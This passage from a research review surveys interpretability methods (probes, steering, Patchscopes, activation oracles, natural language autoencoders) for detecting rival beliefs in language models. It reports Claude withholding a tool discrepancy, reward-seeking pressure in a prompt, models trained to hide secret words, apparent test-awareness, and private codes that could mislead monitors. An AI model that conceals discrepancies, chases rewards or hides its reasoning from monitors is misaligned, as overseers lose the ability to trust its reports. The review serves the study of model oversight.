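The activation at the line break alone carried enough information to recover about 74% of the lost ability, but replacing it with an average in an otherwise normal run had no effect. The last token of the answer seems to hold a second copy of the signal. In the middle layers, removing both activations disrupted error detection more than removing only the one at the answer token. Probes could also predict the model's verdict from other positions after the line break, but restoring those activations didn't help.

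The signal at the line break is therefore sufficient, but not necessary, for much of the model's error detection. If the researchers had only tested removing the signal, they might have concluded that the model doesn't use it.

### What a strong push can show

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use refusal to illustrate what each kind of evidence supports. An accurate probe shows that refusal can be predicted from a layer. A successful intervention shows that changing the layer changes refusal under the tested conditions. Neither shows that the model normally refuses because of that layer's state. *Representation Without Control* (2026) points out that combining a probe with steering is still a stricter test than either alone.

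Since w = μ_yes − μ_no, adding w once moves the average "no" activation to the average "yes" activation. Cox and colleagues added up to 20 times this difference, although a few of their printed examples flipped at just twice the difference. Esakkiraja and colleagues added 4 to 12 times the difference in most tests and up to 30 times in one. At 4 times, no more than 16% of the tool decisions flipped. If the difference between the averages were all that normally separated the two decisions, a much smaller push should have been enough.

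However, a weak effect from an intervention of natural size doesn't rule out a role in the model's normal processing. Cox and colleagues left the prompt's activations unchanged, so later tokens could still attend to whatever had favored the original answer. A larger intervention may be needed to outweigh it.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested the question of size directly. In one task, a Llama model translated English words into Spanish after ten examples. They shuffled the translations in the examples so that the model lost track of the task, then tried to restore the right answer with a steering vector, which was an average of what certain attention heads produce when the examples are correct. In another task, a Qwen model put verbs into the past tense. The table shows the gain in preference for the right answer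 relative to the gain from copying in the normal activation at the chosen layer and every later one, which is set to 1.

| Intervention at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Normal activation from the correct prompt | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Steering vector, scaled to the normal difference | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Steering vector at full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |

At full strength, the vector was 77 times as long as the typical difference between the two prompts' activations in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. Steering worked without recreating the model's normal state at that layer. In Qwen, vectors made for other purposes worked about as well at the same length. These results cover only two combinations of model and task, which the researchers chose because steering was effective there, and neither involves an answer that forms before reasoning.

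For comparison, Shih and colleagues built a case in which an edit did change the value the model used in later computation. Suppose a model has written 5, and a researcher edits the activation at that token to represent 7 but leaves the printed 5 in place. If the next instruction is to add 3, a model that uses the edited value answers 10. If the instruction is to double the number, it answers 14. An edit that only pushed the model toward one particular answer couldn't produce both results.

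In the experiment, models with 7 billion weights learned to track the state of a small puzzle and write it down after each move. After an edit to one hidden part of the state, a Qwen model applied the next move to the edited state 80% of the time in one puzzle and 91% in another, compared with about 2% after random edits. The J-space swaps in Claude meet a similar standard, because replacing 21 with 63 mid-calculation led to the result that follows from 63.

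No test of this kind exists for the early answers. Steering along the directions found by Cox and colleagues and by Esakkiraja and colleagues can change a decision, but this is weak evidence that those directions normally cause it. The evidence for momentary belief is stronger because Yang and Jia edited a single token and stopped before the model wrote anything more, though they chose the steering strength by searching for settings that worked. Kumaran and colleagues have the best evidence of a role in the model's normal processing, because they restored activations that the model itself had produced.

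The same approach could test whether the early answers affect the final ones. Researchers could replace only the activation at the last token before the reasoning, using one from a question that the model answers the other way, and then let the model reason freely. If the final answer often changed, that would show that the early state normally helps to determine it. If it did not change, they would still have to edit the activations at the other prompt tokens, which could hold copies of the early answer.

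## Translating activations into text to compare rival beliefs

A probe can show that an activation is related to Paris, but not what the model represents about Paris. Several newer methods have a language model describe an activation in ordinary sentences. Researchers can then look for rival beliefs without training a probe for each one, but the model that writes the description may add details that aren't in the activation.

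### Patchscopes

Patchscopes, a method from 2024, uses the model itself to translate its activations into text and needs no training. Researchers record an activation in one run and insert it into a second run on an unrelated prompt. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues used a second prompt in which the model's reply began "Sure, I'll tell you about x". They replaced the activation at "x" with the recorded one and let the model continue. If it described Paris, for example, they concluded that the activation encoded Paris.

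The second run receives only this one vector and none of the original text, whereas in forced answering the model can use everything it has read and written so far.

### The belief-dominance score

In one of the study's examples, a prompt states that according to the BBC, the capital of France is New York, and then asks for the capital. The model reasons in writing before it answers. To compare "Paris" and "New York" during the reasoning, the researchers inserted each recorded activation into several layers of the second run, which gave several texts per activation. They then calculated

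ψ(hᵢ,ₗ, b) = 1 if any of the texts names b, and 0 otherwise

BD(g, b) = (1 / (|g| · L)) Σᵢ Σₗ ψ(hᵢ,ₗ, b)

BDDiff = BD(g, b₁) − BD(g, b₂)

Here hᵢ,ₗ is the activation at token i and layer l, g is the reasoning, |g| is its length in tokens and L is the number of layers. BD is the belief dominance of one candidate, and BDDiff is its lead over the other. Suppose the researchers read 20 layers at each of 10 reasoning tokens, for a total of 200 activations. If 120 of them produce "Paris" and 50 produce "New York", the BD scores are 0.60 and 0.25, and the BDDiff for Paris is 0.35. One activation can count toward both candidates.

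The researchers used about a quarter of the layers and skipped tokens where neither name appeared. When the prompt to Gemma 3 27B contained no false claim, the median lead of the true answer was 0.45 without these tokens and 0.10 with them. The answer therefore seems readable at only a minority of positions, which fits the failure of single-token probes on DeepSeek-R1.

### How the prompt shifts the score

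The table shows the median lead of the true answer over the false one for 300 questions per type of prompt. A negative number means the false answer leads.

| Added to the question | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| A neutral mention ("New York is a city") | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| The false claim, with no source | −0.35 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| The false claim, from an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
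| The false claim, from Encyclopedia Britannica | −0.40 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| The false claim, with an instruction to trust the model's own knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| The false claim, with an instruction to trust the user | −0.49 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

The neutral mention is a useful control because it also contains the words "New York". The false claim shifted the score much more, so the shift isn't only due to those words being in the prompt. But a model responding to a false claim will probably also write more about New York, and the activations at the words it writes count toward the score.

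The lead predicted the final answer in 90% of cases, compared with 73.6% for the logit lens on the same layers and 72.8% for counting how often each name appeared in the reasoning. The score therefore contains more information than a word count. A second language model that reads the reasoning, like the text monitor Boppana and colleagues used, would be a harder comparison because it could distinguish claims the first model accepts from claims it rejects.

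In 64% of the cases where the model resisted the false claim, it had still strongly encoded the false answer during its reasoning, although the final logits showed no trace of it. The false answer could be a rival belief that was overridden, or the model may have represented New York only to reject it. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues accept this ambiguity. They define a belief as a representation that guides the model's response, whether or not the model treats it as true.

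### Adding the rival answer

To test causation, the researchers took an activation h′ that decoded to the answer the model had not chosen. They restarted the reasoning and added h′ at every tenth token:

h ← (h + αh′) · ‖h‖ / ‖h + αh′‖

The last factor keeps the activation at its original length, and α was 2. In Gemma and Llama, the model's preference moved in the intended direction, even if only slightly, in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. With a slightly larger α, the final answer changed in 28% of cases. Random noise changed 4.6% of Llama's answers, and an unrelated activation changed 6.5%. When the researchers added h′ while forcing the model to repeat its original reasoning word for word, 19% of the answers still changed, so the effect doesn't depend only on what the model writes.

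The content of the added activation clearly matters. But an activation that decodes to "New York" might make the model more likely to say "New York" when asked almost any question about a city. A better control would use an activation from a passage about, say, the New York subway. If that changed as many answers, the experiment would show this general effect rather than a belief about the capital of France.

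### Agency and self-monitoring

The study uses these measurements to test for one of the possible indicators of consciousness that Patrick Butlin and others listed in 2023. This indicator requires an agent that acts on its beliefs and updates them by monitoring its own thinking. The researchers don't claim that the models are conscious.

The conclusion about agency follows largely from the definitions. If any concept that guides the model's processing counts as a belief and any final answer counts as an action, then almost any model that represents possible answers and picks one has belief-guided agency. The measurements are useful even if one rejects that description.

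The evidence for self-monitoring is weaker than the evidence that dominance affects answers. The researchers gave each model 30 prompts labeled 1, 2 or 3 according to how dominant one answer had been, and asked it to label new prompts. Gemma and Llama were right 42% to 54% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The labels came from earlier runs in which the model had reasoned about the question, but it did no such reasoning in the labeling task, so it was predicting how it would respond, not observing its current state. Each model predicted its own labels better than the other model's, but it might be better at predicting its own answers even without self-monitoring.

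In Gemma, adding an activation for the false answer raised the share of "high" labels for that answer from 17% to 47%, while adding an unrelated activation had little effect. The researchers acknowledge that the model could be responding to the added content through ordinary processing, without a separate mechanism for self-monitoring.

They also measured conflict at each token:

c = φ₁φ₂(1 − |φ₁ − φ₂|)

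where φ₁ and φ₂ are the shares of layers that decode to each answer. Two shares of 0.6 give 0.36, while shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give only 0.018. When told to trust the user, Llama gave the user's answer in 53% of high-conflict cases and 39% of low-conflict ones. When told to trust its own knowledge, it did so slightly more often under high conflict. This may mean that the model detects conflict and then follows the instruction more closely. Or reasoning that discusses both answers at length may produce a high score and also give the model more opportunity to apply the instruction.

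In another test, the researchers strengthened both answers at once in cases where the model had given the true one. This changed 10.3% of the answers when the instruction favored the false answer and 1.4% when it favored the true one. But instructions favoring the false answer already pushed the model toward it, so a disturbance could change more answers in those cases even if the model never detected a conflict.

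### Activation oracles

Patchscopes requires a model to interpret its own activations without any training for the task. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to do it. An activation oracle is a language model that receives activations together with a question, such as whether the original text was positive, and answers in words. At a placeholder token in the oracle's prompt, the researchers add the activation v to the oracle's own activation h, after scaling v to the same length:

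h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The training set had about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about hidden instructions, answering yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting the words before or after the activations the oracle received.

In one test, the oracle read activations from models that had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever naming it. The word was not in the prompt, but the oracle found it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method based on a model's internals.

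A question can also suggest its own answer. If a researcher asks whether the model represents New York as the capital, the oracle may give a plausible answer without finding it in the activation.

### Natural language autoencoders

The method in Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoids this problem because it asks no question. A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model. The verbalizer turns an activation h into a short description, and the reconstructor turns the description back into an activation ĥ. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that let the reconstructor get close to the original. The score is the fraction of variance explained:

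FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. Nothing in the score requires readable English. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on text summaries written by Claude, and then penalized the verbalizer for moving too far from that style.

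In one case, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Claude reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. Text descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out 491 before it used the tool and later relied on that result. An attribution graph, which estimates how much internal features contribute to an output, supported this. A feature for numbers ending in 91 influenced the answer more than a feature for numbers ending in 92 did.

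This is good evidence that two answers competed in one forward pass, though the evidence comes mainly from the attribution graph, not the translation. It is less clear that the answers were rival beliefs, because Claude may have represented 492 only as the number the tool had returned.

In another case, the user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt implied that even numbers would earn a reward. The descriptions suggested that Claude was still considering both odd and even answers. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the activation at one token of the prompt. Claude then gave odd numbers more often. This shows that the edited information can affect the choice, but it doesn't test whether Claude was considering both options. The original behavior was also fragile and did not appear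 in the public version of the model.

### Missing concepts and false confidence

An oracle can fail to report a concept that it has encoded. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained versions of Qwen3-8B to hide a word such as "leaf" or "moon", then trained an oracle on each version's activations. In the clearest comparison, these oracles named their own model's word only 35% of the time, although the researchers had expected each to specialize in its own model. The success rate was 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 94% for an oracle trained on the original model. A probe could still read the word from inside the oracle that failed to name it.

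Perhaps an oracle learns to ignore a concept that is present throughout its training because that concept doesn't help it tell examples apart. A translator that misses a concept for any reason could name only one of two rival answers, making a conflict look like a single belief.

An oracle's stated confidence also doesn't help show whether its answer is right. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested four oracles on 20 secret words. One oracle reported 100% confidence both when it correctly named "blue" and when it gave a wrong answer. Across the four oracles, the AUROC of stated confidence for separating right answers from wrong ones was between 0.40 and 0.53, about the same as guessing. Sampling 20 answers and counting how often the most common one appeared worked much better. In the "blue" example, this method gave 75%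 for the correct answer and 10% for the wrong one.

The most accurate method was to give the oracle all 20 words and compare the probabilities it assigned to them. Accuracy rose from 22–43% to 53–65%, and AUROC was above 0.92 for every oracle. However, this method makes the probabilities add up to 1. If "Paris" and "New York" each got 50%, the activation might contain both answers, or it might contain only one that the oracle can't identify. An even split among 20 sampled answers would be just as ambiguous.

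### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes the method as turning Claude's thoughts into text. In the more cautious technical paper, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions often contain false details about the text the model has read, and that training did not make these errors less frequent. They recommend reading descriptions for general themes and trusting a claim more if it recurs at several tokens.

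Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the reconstruction score measures the wrong thing. Suppose a description links an activation to words like "sorry" and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first part is enough to identify the activation, the reconstructor could rebuild it equally well even if the second part were missing or false.

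The researchers apply similar reasoning to descriptions in which Claude seems to suspect it is being tested. These descriptions were more common in safety tests than in ordinary use, and usually became less common when the researchers made the test prompts more realistic. This shows that the descriptions track some difference between tests and ordinary use. But the activation might represent only that a prompt looks artificial, without Claude believing that the conversation is a test.

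Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that no reconstruction score can rule out misleading descriptions. If the verbalizer swapped "Paris" and "New York" in everything it wrote and the reconstructor swapped them back, the reconstructed activations, and therefore the score, would stay the same, but a human reader would conclude that the wrong answer was dominant. This is an extreme example of a private code, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such codes in their autoencoders.

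Denamganaï also tested how much a reader learns from the descriptions, using Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. A language model acting as judge had to choose between a true account of a conversation and close false versions, such as one with "trademark" changed to "copyright". A score of 0% means the judge did no better than with descriptions of other conversations, and 100% means a perfect ranking. With the descriptions, the judge scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. With the transcript, it scored 92% to 100%. With an activation oracle's answers, it scored 19%, little better than with the descriptions. Yet the descriptions were good enough to identify which conversation an activation came from, with scores of 58% to 74% for Qwen.

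A reader can check facts about a conversation in the transcript. Rival beliefs are harder to check because the text may not reveal them, so Denamganaï also tested whether readers could tell when a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer. A linear probe could detect this from the activation, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint. The models tested were fairly small, and the autoencoders for Claude may do better.

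### Evidence that two beliefs are present at once

A translator would have to find both answers in the same activation, or show that both reach the position where the model chooses between them. An average over a whole response can't establish this. If New York is active in the first half of the reasoning and Paris in the second, their dominance scores could be similar even though the two were never active together. The conflict score comes closer because it compares the answers at one token, but the translator may decode "Paris" and "New York" from different layers.

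Only 0.5% of the nearly 10 million texts that Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues generated named both answers. But the prompt asks about a single "x", which encourages the model to describe one thing, so this low rate doesn't show that the answers rarely coexist. A more informative measure would be how often the same activation produced both names across separate texts, compared with the rate for activations known to contain only one answer.

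The twin models of Pham and colleagues would provide such a comparison. Given the same prompt about Niels Cavalli, a reliable translator should find both of his universities in the conflicted copy and only the original in the clean copy. The universities are invented, so the translator couldn't produce them from general knowledge. Researchers would have to score each name separately so that a higher probability for one didn't lower the other's. They would also have to keep both copies out of the translator's training to avoid the blind spots that Bersia and Gaintseva found.

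The translator would also have to distinguish a claim from a mention. If a prompt to the clean copy stated that Cavalli did not attend the second university, the activation might well contain the university's name, but the translator should not report that the model believes he studied there.

Finally, researchers could remove the representation of one university from the conflicted copy's activation. If the translation still mentioned the other university, and the model became less likely to answer with the removed one, this would be strong evidence that the activation had contained two separate representations and that the model was using at least the one they removed. Repeating the test with the other university would show whether the model was using both.
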